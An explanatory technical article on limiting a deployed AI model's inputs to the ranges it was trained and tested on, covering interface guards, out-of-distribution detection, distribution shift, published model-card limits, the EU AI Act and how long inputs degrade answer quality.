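# Restricting deployed AI models to the kinds of input seen in training

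## Why models are kept to the inputs they were trained on

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples, and nobody can predict with much confidence how it will behave on inputs unlike them. One response is to restrict the inputs a deployed model receives. The operator adds a check at the interface that accepts only inputs of a certain length, language, format and media type. Engineers in aviation and automated driving routinely work with stated operating limits. The practice is less settled for language models, which people use for almost anything, and it is debatable whether such limits make a system safer.

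A company might test its customer-support chatbot, built on a large language model, on a few thousand questions before launch, nearly all of them short English text. If a customer then uploads a 200-page scanned contract in Tamil and asks how to cancel it early, nothing stops the bot from answering. It will probably return a fluent paragraph, but the company hasn't measured how often its answers to requests like this are right.

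In *One ruler to measure them all*, Kim, Russell and colleagues (2025) tested language models in 26 languages, mostly on finding a sentence hidden in a long text. At 8,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), accuracy was 11 points higher in the five languages with the largest Wikipedias than in the five with the smallest. At 128,000 tokens, the gap was 34 points. Because the language gap widened with length, separate tests on long English text and short Tamil text would probably have overestimated accuracy on long Tamil text.

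Those models date from 2024 and early 2025. *MGAL* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve mostly newer ones, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on United Nations reports of up to 128,000 tokens in six languages. The models were good at picking out particular words and facts but much weaker on whole sentences, paragraphs and documents, and their text could read smoothly while departing from the facts of the source. The size of these gaps has probably changed with newer models. For the contract, the main concern is a smooth but inaccurate answer, because a support agent skimming the reply would not notice the error.

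### Envelopes, distributions and guards

The *training distribution* is the probability distribution from which the training examples are drawn. It determines which inputs occur and how often. An input is *in-distribution* if it comes from that distribution and *out-of-distribution* (OOD) if it does not. The *training envelope* is, more crudely, the range of inputs that the training data cover, such as "text in forty languages, up to 100,000 tokens". The *tested envelope* is the range on which the model's quality and safety have been measured. It is usually narrower than the training envelope, and far narrower for the chatbot. The underlying language model was very likely trained on Tamil, contracts and long documents, but the company's staff tested none of these.

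An *interface guard* is a fixed rule that accepts or rejects each input before it reaches the model, based on a property that a program can check, such as "typed text, in English, at most 1,000 words". The system also needs a *fallback* for rejected inputs, such as transferring the customer to a human agent. Telling the model to stay on its subject is not a guard, because the model itself has to follow the instruction. *OffTopicEval* (2025) tested 20 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) that were instructed to serve a single purpose, and found that they often failed to refuse off-topic requests disguised as on-topic ones.

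A guard can check that an input falls within the envelope, but not that it comes from the training distribution. The chatbot's guard would pass a sonnet about tax law or a list of chemical reagents because both are short English text, though neither resembles anything in the company's tests. Scoring how much an input differs from the training data requires a statistical method called an *out-of-distribution (OOD) detector*.

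### The argument for guards

The case for restricting a model's inputs starts with how engineers come to trust a component. A reviewer can read the instructions that determine how conventional software behaves and find out what it will do with an odd input, but a learned component's behaviour is determined by data. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues draw this contrast in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), a white paper from the aviation, rail and car industries, and add that the training set is only a sample of the input space. Engineers therefore have to learn about the component mainly by testing it.

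A test result is evidence about how a model performs on inputs like those in the test. The model may perform well or badly on other inputs, but no one has checked. The US standards institute NIST therefore wants accuracy figures to come with test sets "representative of conditions of expected use". *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) gives the example of an automated car that is safe on a highway in clear weather but may not be safe to deploy on city roads or in a storm.

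If a guard keeps inputs within the tested range, the test measurements apply to the inputs the model actually receives. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) similarly says that safety claims hold only within a stated *operational design domain*, the conditions under which a system is meant to work. NIST's *Measure*, part of a playbook for managing AI risks, advises developers to define the operating conditions and their limits, log attempts to use the system beyond them, and show that it can fail safely there.

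Khlaaf concludes that a general-purpose model with no stated operating limits has so many possible uses that assessing its safety becomes intractable. By comparison, aviation authorities approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no standard procedure for approving a "generic" vehicle.

A guard does not improve the model's answers. It checks only length, language and format, so it cannot ensure that the inputs it accepts resemble the test inputs in the ways that matter. According to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, a summary of that report, evaluations before deployment do not always predict real-world behaviour. The argument also supports limiting a model to the kinds of input it was tested on, which is stricter than limiting it to the kinds it was trained on. Training on Tamil contracts is a reason to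 expect some competence with them, but that competence still has to be measured.

### Objections

Large models often do well where the make-up of their training data would suggest otherwise. In Kim and colleagues' tests on texts of 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, models scored highest on retrieval tasks in Polish, at 88%. English, which dominates most models' training data, came sixth with 83.9%. Chinese came fourth from last with 62.1%, although one of the model families had been trained with a particular focus on English and Chinese. An operator who admitted languages by their share of the training data could easily have admitted Chinese before Polish. This is a good reason not to guess from the training data which inputs a model handles well, but a weaker objection to finding out by measurement.

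The range of inputs seen in training is also hard to define. Few outsiders know what went into a large language model, and the data are so broad that hardly anything is clearly absent from them. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) illustrates the difficulty. To be nearly sure that an input was new to a model, the experimenters trained a small one from scratch on machine-written children's stories, which they expected to contain no spelling mistakes, and then introduced typos. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that, for image classifiers, the only unambiguously in-distribution inputs are the training examples themselves.

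Restricting a model's inputs also means rejecting some that it would have handled correctly. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, measured this for a model that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They put three *monitors* in series. A monitor is any component that watches a running model and can reject an input or an output. Together the monitors caught about half of the images on which the model erred, but they also rejected correctly handled images amounting to 31% of the whole test set. Dario and colleagues judge that availability is still too low for safety-critical use. A support desk can tolerate more false rejections than a landing aircraft, but each one still leaves a customer waiting for a human.

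### Three ways for inputs to change

How much a guard can help depends on what has changed between testing and use. For an input x with right answer y, p(x) describes how often each input occurs, and p(y|x) describes how the right answer depends on the input.

**Covariate shift** is a change in the form of inputs, in which the distribution p(x) changes but p(y|x) stays the same. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night, where a stop sign is still a stop sign. For the chatbot, an example would be a familiar question about refunds that arrives as a photograph of a letter written in Tamil.

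**Semantic shift** is a change in content. In classification, it means that inputs from new classes appear. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) expresses it as a difference in the distribution of labels, P_test(Y) ≠ P_train(Y). For example, a classifier that can answer only "cat" or "dog" has no correct answer for a frog. A language model has no fixed list of answers, so the boundary between familiar and new content is less clear, but a question about a contract's liability clauses is new content for a bot whose tests covered billing.

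**Concept shift** is a change in the correct answer to the same input. p(y|x) changes, while p(x) may stay the same. For example, if a company shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14, customers may still ask the same question, but the old answer is now wrong. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists "conditional shift" and "concept drift" as other names for concept shift.

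Hodge and colleagues count concept shift as one kind of semantic shift, and *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) notes that people in computer vision often use the two terms interchangeably. The distinction is still worth keeping because a guard that catches one kind of shift can miss another. A rule about length, language and format catches covariate shift that changes one of those properties, and the scanned contract would fail on all three. The rule misses new content in short English text. No check that looks only at the input can detect concept shift, because the input is the same as before, so the company has to update the model or the documents it draws on.

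*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual notion of concept shift is ill-defined where training and deployment inputs do not overlap. For example, if the training data contained nothing like a Tamil contract, there is no training p(y|x) for such contracts to compare with the one in deployment. To find out how well the model handles them, someone would have to collect new examples with known answers.

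### Permitted, familiar and correct

Whether an operator permits an input, whether it resembles the training data, and whether the model gets it right are separate matters. Guérin and colleagues formalise the last two as sets, and Dario and colleagues add the set of permitted inputs:

- The *permitted conditions* are the inputs that satisfy the stated operating limits. People write these limits down, and a program can often check them.
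- The *in-distribution inputs*, D_ID, are those that come from the same distribution as the training data. The edge of this set is fuzzy.
- The *model scope*, D_f = {x : f(x) is correct}, holds the inputs on which a given model f is in fact right. It differs from model to model, so retraining will usually move it. In operation nobody can check membership directly, since that would take knowing the right answer already.

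Training examples do not always fall within the conditions in which a model is permitted to operate. Of the 12,212 training images of runways that Dario and colleagues had, only 7,868 (64%) showed the aircraft within the permitted range of positions and angles, and they discarded the rest before training. Their diagram nevertheless places all training data inside the permitted conditions because, they say, developers generally collect data to match those limits.

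A safe system needs inputs in D_f, but guards and OOD detectors use the other two sets as proxies for it. These proxies can err by including inputs outside D_f or by excluding inputs within it.

Guérin and colleagues use the term *model generalisation* for correct answers on out-of-distribution inputs. They gradually brightened the test photographs of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes. The classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4% at the first step, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. If the images at the first step already count as out-of-distribution, a detector that rejects them all discards about four correct answers for every error it catches.

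A fixed rule can do just as badly. In the runway experiment, the rule limited the aircraft's position and angles to reasonable ranges taken from a realistic landing approach. Used alone, it rejected 20.5% of the test images. Based on the published shares, the model was wrong on about 22% of the rejected images, against 20% of all images, so rejecting the same number at random would have caught nearly as many errors. The experiment tested only one small model on synthetic images, and the rule could not check weather or light because the dataset doesn't record them.

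*In-distribution errors*, conversely, are wrong answers on inputs that resemble the training data. The classifier in the brightness test misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. To see how much such errors matter, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector, which they could do because they knew the origin of every image. Even in the most favourable case, when the unfamiliar images showed objects from new classes, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in at least half of the 18 experiments. It missed more when the images were blurry or too bright, or when an attacker had altered them. An in-distribution error whose output also looks plausible is a *silent failure*, a wrong answer that raises no alarm.

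## Writing down which inputs are allowed

An operator writes a guard's rules by setting a range or a list of allowed values for each property the guard checks, such as length, language or number of images. Deciding where each range should end is harder, and so is working out who knows enough to decide.

An operator could base the ranges on three kinds of limit. *Trained limits* mark the edge of the training envelope, and *tested limits* mark the edge of the tested envelope. *Supported limits* are those the developer publishes as the intended range of use. The developer knows all three. A deployer (a company that builds a product on someone else's model) usually knows only the supported limits and the results of its own tests.

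A deployer can easily overestimate what its tests show. Suppose the support company's test set has 3,000 questions, one 900 words long and the rest under 150. If the company sets its limit at the longest question tested, it permits 900-word questions after testing only one. It would do better to count the tests in each range of lengths. If a model makes no errors on n questions drawn at random from a range, the true error rate there could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Thirty correct answers out of 30 are therefore compatible with an error rate of 10%, and ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 correct answers with no errors.

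### The limits of Llama 4

Meta released the Llama 4 family of open-weight models in April 2025, with a smaller version called Scout and a larger one called Maverick. Its documents give unusually many numbers, so readers can compare the different kinds of limit.

Meta trained Llama 4 on 200 languages, over 100 of them with more than a billion tokens each, according to its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025). The model card, a document that developers publish alongside a model, lists only 12 supported languages and puts use in any others out of scope, according to the copy on NVIDIA's page *llama-4-scout-17b-16e-instruct*. Tamil, for example, is very probably among the 200 training languages but is not one of the 12 supported ones.

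The image limits narrow in the same way. In pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, Meta gave the models up to 48 images at a time. It reports good results in later tests with up to eight, while the model card gives five as the number tested. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent synthesis of the public documents, calls the card's figure the more conservative one and advises assuming that image limits depend on the host and the software.

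| Property | In training | In reported tests | In the model card |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Languages | 200 | Average scores on multilingual tests | 12 supported |
| Images per prompt | Up to 48 | Good results with up to eight | Tested up to five |
| Text length (Scout) | 256,000 tokens | Retrieval from long text; predicting 10 million tokens of code | 10 million tokens |

Text length does not follow the pattern. Meta trained Scout on texts of up to 256,000 tokens but offers it for texts about 39 times as long, so deployers cannot assume that developers always publish the narrowest of their limits. Meta tested Scout beyond the training length by having it find a planted sentence and predict the next token of code, but these tasks are a small part of what people do with long documents.

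The companies that host Scout have set lower limits on input length. *The Llama 4 Herd* reports that Cloudflare started at 131,000 tokens and Amazon's Bedrock service at 3.5 million. Long inputs take up a lot of memory, and the paper attributes such caps to speed and stability, so a deployer can learn little from them about the quality of the answers.

One of Llama 4's limits applies to language and images together. *Llama 4*, Meta's documentation page for developers, lists the same 12 languages and the same limit of five images, but adds that image understanding is English-only. A guard that checked the language and the number of images separately would accept a question in Thai about a photograph, since Thai is a supported language and one image is within the limit. To enforce the documented limit, the deployer needs a rule that accepts images only when the text is in English.

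Meta leaves enforcement to whoever deploys the model. The card allows deployers to train the model further for other languages but makes them responsible for doing so safely. Anyone who uses more than five images should do additional testing and has to manage the risks. The card recommends separate filters, such as Llama Guard, but these check for harmful content and attacks, not for unsupported languages or too many images. The card's suggested instructions list the 12 supported languages but then tell the model to reply in whatever language the user speaks, so a customer who wrote in Tamil, which is not one of the 12, would probably get an answer in Tamil.

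### Documents for more recent models

Developers still publish limits in this form, but they use the word "supported" differently. *Amazon Nova 2 Lite*, AWS's December 2025 service card for one of its models, claims support for over 200 languages and "optimization" for 15. The figure of 200 probably describes the training data, because Amazon told Stanford CRFM for its *Amazon Transparency Report* that it had curated data from over 200 languages, with particular emphasis on the same 15.

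For safety, the more important limit in the Nova card is that Amazon intends the model's guardrails only for the 15 optimised languages, which do not include Tamil. A 200-page Tamil contract would fit within the card's 400-page document limit, and Tamil may well count as a supported language, but the guardrails that should catch a harmful answer were not designed for it. AWS advises customers who use languages outside the 15 to check the output carefully.

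Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*, the card for an open-weight family released in 2026, gives two figures for supported languages. Its introduction lists support for over 140, but its list of capabilities gives "out-of-the-box support" for more than 35 and pre-training on more than 140. The list does not name the 35, and a deployer cannot build a guard from a count without knowing which languages to accept. The limits on sound and video are easier to use. Audio can last up to 30 seconds, and only three of the five model sizes accept it. Video can last up to 60 seconds at one frame per second. Google Cloud's *Gemma 4 26B A4B IT* (2026), which covers a version that Google runs on its own servers, gives an exact context length of 262,144 tokens. A host can enforce this kind of limit because every request passes through its servers, but someone who downloads the model has to build the check.

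Meta's Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model from August 2026, comes with less information about languages than Llama 4 did. Meta trained it on data from more than 100 languages. NVIDIA's model card, *Muse Glimmer* (2026), states that the model "has not been evaluated on every language represented in its training data", but does not identify the languages that Meta did evaluate. It lists Meta's methods for collecting training and testing data as "Undisclosed". The card advises deployers to run their own safety evaluation and add guardrails, which is sensible but leaves them to work out the tested range of inputs for themselves.

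The limit in force can also be unintentionally lower than the published one. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, a guide to running the model on a personal computer, warns that a common server program divides its total context among parallel requests. The guide's main example splits 131,072 tokens among four requests, so each gets 32,768. A request that runs out of room produces neither an answer nor an error message, so someone testing the model would count it as a wrong answer and could easily blame the model.

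### Ranges and their empty corners

Chemists have faced a similar problem for longer. They use statistical models to predict properties like toxicity from numbers that describe a molecule, such as its weight or how readily it dissolves in fat. The *applicability domain* of such a model is the range of molecules for which its predictions are reliable enough to use. The OECD, whose guidance regulators rely on, requires developers to define this domain clearly. Chemists have not agreed on how to draw its boundary, and the common methods differ mainly in how they handle combinations of variables. The separate checks on Llama 4's languages and images also mishandled combinations.

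Suppose a training set has 31 molecules, each described by two variables, x and y, scaled to run from 0 to 10. The variables rise together. Eleven molecules lie on the diagonal, at (0, 0), (1, 1) and so on up to (10, 10). The other twenty lie one step off it, at points such as (4, 5) and (5, 4). The model is then given a new molecule at (1, 9).

The simplest method checks each variable against its range in training. Both 1 and 9 lie between 0 and 10, so the new molecule passes. Range checks accept everything inside a rectangle, but here the training data occupy only a narrow band from one corner to the opposite one. The other two corners are empty, and (1, 9) is in one of them.

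*Principal component analysis* can remove these corners. It replaces the original variables with new ones that follow the directions in which the data vary most. In the example, these are proportional to the sum x + y and the difference y − x. In training, the sum runs from 0 to 20 and the difference only from −1 to 1. The new molecule has a sum of 10, in the middle of the range, but a difference of 8, so a range check on the new variables rejects it. The method works well here because x and y have a straight-line relationship. If the data followed a curve, the rotated rectangle would contain empty space too.

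*Leverage* comes from linear regression. It measures how far a point lies from the centre of the training data, relative to how much the data spread in that direction:

h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x

Here X is a table with one row per training molecule, and x is the corresponding row for the new molecule. Each row starts with a 1 for the regression's constant term. A common warning level is 3p/n, where p is the number of columns and n is the number of training molecules. In the example, that is 3 × 3/31, or 0.29. The new molecule's leverage is 1/31 + 8²/20, or about 3.2, so the method rejects it. The 20 is the sum of the squared differences y − x over the training set. The sum x + y adds nothing to the leverage because its value for the new molecule equals the training average.

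A fourth method measures the distance from the new point to the nearest training point. The closest training molecules to (1, 9) are at (4, 5) and (5, 6), both 5 away, while every training molecule has a neighbour 1 away. The developer has to choose a scale for each variable and a cut-off, and a poor choice of either can spoil the result.

Density methods estimate how crowded the training data are around a point. One such method centers a small bell curve on each training molecule and adds up the curves' heights at the new point. With curves of width 1, the total at (5, 5), in the middle of the band, is about 500,000 times the total at (1, 9).

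All the methods except the simplest reject (1, 9), but they do not always agree. Suppose the training set lacks its middle, leaving only molecules with both variables at 2 or below, or both at 8 or above. A new molecule at (5, 5) falls in the gap between these two clusters, yet it has the lowest possible leverage because it sits exactly at their average. Only the distance and density methods show that no training molecule is nearby.

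| Method | (1, 9), beside the full band | (5, 5), with the middle missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Range of each variable | Accepts | Accepts |
| Ranges after principal component analysis | Rejects | Accepts |
| Leverage | Rejects | Accepts |
| Distance to nearest training point | Rejects (5.0) | Rejects (4.2) |
| Density | Rejects | Rejects |

Computing distance or density requires access to the data. A chemist with a few hundred training molecules can compute both. The support company cannot measure the distance from a customer's question to the 40 trillion tokens Meta trained Scout on, but it could measure the distance to its own test questions. It would first have to turn each question into a list of numbers, usually with a neural network, which would make the rule an OOD detector rather than a simple guard.

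The practical remedy is to set the guard's limits for combinations of properties, such as language and length. If the company has tested English up to 10,000 words and Tamil up to 200, a list of allowed languages and a single maximum length of 10,000 words would admit a 10,000-word Tamil contract. A separate maximum for each language would exclude it.

The number of combinations grows quickly, though. Twelve languages, five length bands and zero to five images make 360 combinations. Ruling out an error rate above 1% takes about 300 test questions per combination, even if the model makes no errors, so the company would need 108,000 questions. It would need far fewer if it tested only the few combinations that customers often use and kept the others closed until someone needed them.

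### The convex hull in high dimensions

Another way to define the region that training data cover is to take the *convex hull* of the data points, which is the smallest region that contains them and has no dents or holes. On a flat sheet, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. In the example with the full band, the hull excludes (1, 9) without any choice of scale or cut-off. People often say a model is *interpolating* when a new input falls inside the hull and *extrapolating* when it falls outside, and many assume that models interpolate well and extrapolate badly.

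*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues that with more than about 100 variables, new points almost never fall inside the hull. It cites a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the probability that a new point falls inside the hull of N earlier ones tends to 1 if N is greater than 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if N is smaller. The theorem concerns the limit, so the formula is only a rough guide for any particular d, but the number of points needed clearly grows fast, from about 1,100 for 30 dimensions to about 11 trillion for 100.

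The results are similar for real images. The experimenters used a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, which represents each image internally as 512 numbers. When they compared images on 10 of these numbers, chosen at random, 90% of the ImageNet test images fell inside the hull of a million training images. With 20 numbers the share was 26%, and with 30 it was 1%. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that models in current use are always extrapolating, and that whether an input is inside the hull indicates little about how well a model will perform.

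An input can fall outside the hull without being far from the data. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) compares ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs with versions whose pixels were randomly shuffled. Test images lay outside the hull in both cases, but the ordinary ones were much closer to it.

Bonnasse-Gahot's direct reply, *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (2022), disputes that models are extrapolating at all. He trained small image classifiers and used a second network to compress the 128 numbers in their last hidden layer. Eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough to keep the classifier's accuracy, and nearly all test images fell inside the training hull in this compressed space.

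That argument is open to an objection Balestriero and colleagues had already raised, which is that compression can make points outside a hull appear to lie inside it. No corner of a high-dimensional cube lies inside the hull of the other corners, but when they used eight common techniques to compress the corners to two dimensions, many appeared to. Bonnasse-Gahot uses a different compression that preserves what the classifier needs, but it could still move points into the hull.

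His second finding does not depend on who is right about this. When each image was compressed to 16 numbers, about half the test images fell inside the hull, so he could check whether being inside predicted correct classification. It did so unreliably. Distance to the nearest training image predicted errors much better, both there and in the original 128 dimensions. Images inside the hull but far from any training example were more likely to be misclassified, while images just outside it were usually classified correctly. The exceptions were mostly networks that already performed poorly. He tested small classifiers on two simple image collections, so the result may not carry over to language models.

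Simple range checks reject far fewer valid inputs than the hull does, but they also accept a great deal of nonsense. Suppose a training set has 50,000 examples with 784 variables each, the number of pixels in a small image of a handwritten digit, and that the variables are independent. A new example from the same distribution fails the check on one variable only if its value is the lowest or highest of 50,001, which has a probability of 2/50,001. It passes all 784 checks with probability (1 − 2/50,001)^784, or about 97%. By the formula above, the hull would need roughly 10^115 training examples to accept new points reliably. However, range checks built from a large set of colour photographs would also accept an image of random static, because nearly every pixel takes nearly every brightness in at least one photograph.

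The hull result undermines one common justification for input limits, that a model working within them only has to fill in the gaps between examples it has seen. A short English question about refunds may satisfy every rule in a guard, but its content has thousands of dimensions and may still lie outside the hull of the training data.

This finding weakens limits based on testing much less. The test images in these experiments came from the same source as the training images, and good classifiers get most of the test images right even though nearly all lie outside the hull. Test results therefore still apply to similar new inputs, inside or outside the hull. Guards also use very few variables. A few thousand test questions can cover a range of lengths and image counts quite densely, so a range for these properties is still informative, provided someone has checked for combinations of values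 that have no tests.

### Input data in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will require some developers to put limits of this kind in writing. Under Article 13, providers of *high-risk* systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control safety functions in machinery, must supply instructions for use. These must include, "when appropriate", specifications for the input data or other relevant information about the data used for training, validation and testing. They must also include the accuracy the provider has tested and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect it.

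Article 26 requires deployers to use the system according to those instructions. To the extent they control the input data, Article 26(4) also requires them to ensure that it is "relevant and sufficiently representative" for the system's intended purpose. A guard could help a deployer keep to the provider's specifications, but it could hardly show that the data is representative, because it checks one input at a time and representativeness is a property of the whole collection. For example, every CV that reaches a hiring system might be in the right language and format while nearly all come from one group of applicants.

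Neither duty applies yet, because an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, *The National Law Review*, July 2026). The rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of what they are used for, such as hiring or credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as machinery.

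An ordinary support chatbot would usually not count as high-risk. The company behind it might benefit more from Article 53, which has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. It requires providers of these models to tell companies that build on them the format and maximum size of inputs and, where applicable, to give them information on the training and testing data. The Act exempts free and open-source models from this duty unless they pose a systemic risk. Gemma 4 and Muse Glimmer are probably exempt, since both are released under the open-source Apache 2.0 licence.

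## Limiting the length of inputs and conversations

Length is the easiest property for a guard to check, because a program only has to count, but choosing the limit is harder. A model with a million-token window will accept a 200-page English contract (about 106,000 tokens at 400 words a page), but its answers about the contract may be less reliable than its answers about a two-page letter. The size of this gap depends on the model and the question, and newer models have narrowed it far more for some questions than for others.

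### Why long inputs are harder

A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models, works by comparing tokens. The comparison ignores word order unless the network adds information about position. Many models add this information with *rotary position encoding*. The network treats the numbers that represent a token as pairs of coordinates, each giving a point on a plane, and rotates each point by an angle proportional to the token's position in the text. When the network compares two tokens, the result depends on the difference between their angles, and therefore on how far apart the tokens are.

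Each pair rotates at its own speed. In a common setup with 64 pairs, numbered from 0 to 63, pair i turns by 10,000^(−i/64) radians per token. The first pair completes a full turn about every six tokens, and the last takes about 54,000. If no training text was longer than 4,096 tokens, the last pair's angles never differed by more than 27 degrees in training, but they differ by 198 degrees for two tokens 30,000 apart. Developers usually deal with this by slowing the rotation and then training the model on longer texts.

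Long inputs also dilute the comparisons. For each token it produces, the network scores the earlier tokens for relevance and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Suppose one token holds the answer and scores 10, while every other token scores 0. The relevant token gets 96% of the attention weight among 1,000 tokens, 18% among 100,000, and 2% among a million. A network can compensate by learning to score relevant tokens higher, and real models run many such comparisons in parallel, so dilution makes long inputs harder to handle but doesn't set a hard limit on their length.

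Models are also trained on few long texts. Few documents run to 100,000 tokens, and training on long examples takes a lot of compute, so developers usually train on short texts first and add a stage of longer ones later. Further training can undo what the model learned in that stage. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a stage that extended the models' range to 256,000 tokens. Fine-tuning on short examples then made retrieval from long inputs collapse, and the developers needed another round of training on long examples to restore it. After that round, the larger model scored 90.7% at 8,000 tokens on RULER, a set of artificial tasks about finding and combining facts, but 65.2% at 128,000 and 43.9% at 256,000. Two later training stages raised the RULER scores again although neither used long documents, so the length of the training examples doesn't fully predict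 how well a model handles long inputs.

*Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) compared models trained with different maximum text lengths and found that longer training texts improved predictions at first and then made them worse. The decline tended to begin once the training length was roughly 10 to 100 times the average length of the test texts, though the evidence for this range is only suggestive. If it holds, a model built for very long documents could be slightly worse at the short questions that make up most of a support desk's work.

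A model's accuracy can also depend on where the relevant information appears in the input. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a model that chooses among fixed options, on inputs of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. All three became less accurate as the input grew, and they did worst when the sentence they needed was near the middle. A model may therefore be more likely to miss a cancellation clause on page 100 of the contract than one on page 1.

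### Advertised windows and measured quality

A model's *context window* is the largest number of tokens it can process at once, including its instructions, any documents and the conversation so far. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) lists windows from 200,000 tokens for Claude Opus 4.5 to 1.05 million for GPT-5.6 Sol. The larger window would hold *War and Peace*, which is about 753,000 tokens long. These figures measure how much text the software accepts and don't show how good the answers are at that length.

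In the first popular test, from 2023, the model had to retrieve one sentence hidden in a long text. Testers have since made the task harder. In MRCR, a long conversation contains several identical requests, and the model has to reproduce the answer to a specific one. OpenAI's September 2026 model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives results for the version with eight such requests. GraphWalks fills the context window with a list of one-way links between randomly named points. The model has to find either every point that links directly to a given one (the "parents" task) or every point a certain number of steps away (the "search" task). Anthropic published GraphWalks results in June 2026, using scores that combine the share of the right points that the model found with the share of its listed points that were right.

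| Test | Model | Shorter inputs | Longer inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MRCR, eight requests | GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% (256,000–512,000 tokens) | 96.3% (512,000–1 million) |
| MRCR, eight requests | GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% | 73.8% |
| GraphWalks, parents | Claude Mythos 5 | 99.96% (256,000 tokens) | 97.5% (1 million) |
| GraphWalks, search | Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1% | 79.4% |
| GraphWalks, search | GPT-5.5 | 73.7% | 45.4% |

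The best models now retrieve text almost perfectly from inputs that were too long for earlier models. GPT-5.4 scored only 36.6% on the longest MRCR inputs, according to the website CodingFleet, which reproduces an earlier OpenAI table. A length limit based on tests of one model can therefore become needlessly strict when the company switches to the next. A model's usable length also depends on the task. Between the same two input lengths, Mythos 5 lost about 2 points on one GraphWalks task and 12 on the other. Customers could not submit the longest GraphWalks problems, because they exceed the million-token limit of Anthropic's public service.

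Retrieval is also the kind of task that long inputs harm least. *Highlight-Then-Summarize* (2026) reports seven tests of Claude Opus 5 with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. The model scored 100% on MRCR, a retrieval test, and between 12% and 64% on the other six, which included questions about financial documents, answers with citations, and summaries. The tests use different scales and the experimenters limited answers to 4,000 tokens, so length cannot explain all the difference. Still, a company whose customers want summaries should not base its input limit on a retrieval score.

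Some texts are much harder for models than others of the same length. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (Jain and Velingker, 2026) gave models a list of about 26,000 random words, or 128,000 tokens, and asked for the five consecutive words that were in alphabetical order. At its highest reasoning setting, Claude Opus 4.6 found them 97% of the time. When the list also contained eight scattered near misses, each in alphabetical order except for two swapped neighbouring words, no model scored above 2%. When the near misses were close to the right answer instead, Opus 4.6 scored 98%.

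Even without near misses, GPT-5.4's score fell from 92% to 10% when the experimenters switched to a list of 60,000 shorter words with the same number of tokens. A guard that counts tokens would not distinguish between the two lists.

Many of these failures happened because models ran out of tokens for reasoning. GPT-5.4 improved from 62% to 92% on the plain list when it could output up to 128,000 tokens instead of 16,000. Near misses also lowered scores less in real documents, where Opus 4.6 fell from 61% to 49% and GPT-5.4 stayed at 36%. A contract is closer to those documents than to random words, but it may well contain several termination clauses that differ only in a detail, and the customer needs the one that applies.

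Long inputs can also make a model more likely to invent an answer. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 26 models at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, and the median loss of accuracy at the longer length was 10.4 percentage points. When asked about things the documents didn't mention, Llama 4 Scout made up an answer 44% of the time at the shorter length and 52% at the longer one. Even the longer length is only about 1% of the 10 million tokens Meta advertises for the model. The support company should include questions with no answer in its tests, since a customer may well ask about a cancellation right that the contract doesn't grant.

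Limiting inputs to a fixed fraction of the context window is a poor substitute for such tests. *Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) recommends staying below 40% of the maximum because the score of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, fell by 45.5% when inputs reached 40–50% of its window. But Mythos 5 scored 97.5% on the GraphWalks parents task with its window full, while Scout invented answers to nearly half of the unanswerable questions with only 0.3% of its window filled.

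Operators also need a margin for counting errors. Each model family divides text into tokens differently, so a guard that uses one counter for all of them will be slightly wrong. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026) describes tests in which the experimenters subtracted a buffer from each model's context window to cover these errors and the fixed parts of the prompt. They cut Claude Haiku 4.5's window from 200,000 tokens to 150,000, and GPT-5.4's from 272,000 to 262,000. Such a buffer prevents overflow but does not address the quality of answers near the limit.

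### Capping conversations

A conversation can become a long input even if every message is short, because the model usually processes the whole history again at each turn. *FronTalk* (2026) tested this with dialogues in which a user asks for a series of changes to a website. Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 did well in early turns and much worse in later ones, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro held up fairly well. In a small follow-up with 12 dialogues, limiting how much history Claude 4 Sonnet received improved its results, even with a limit of 10,000 tokens, but they were still well below its results when it got everything in a single turn.

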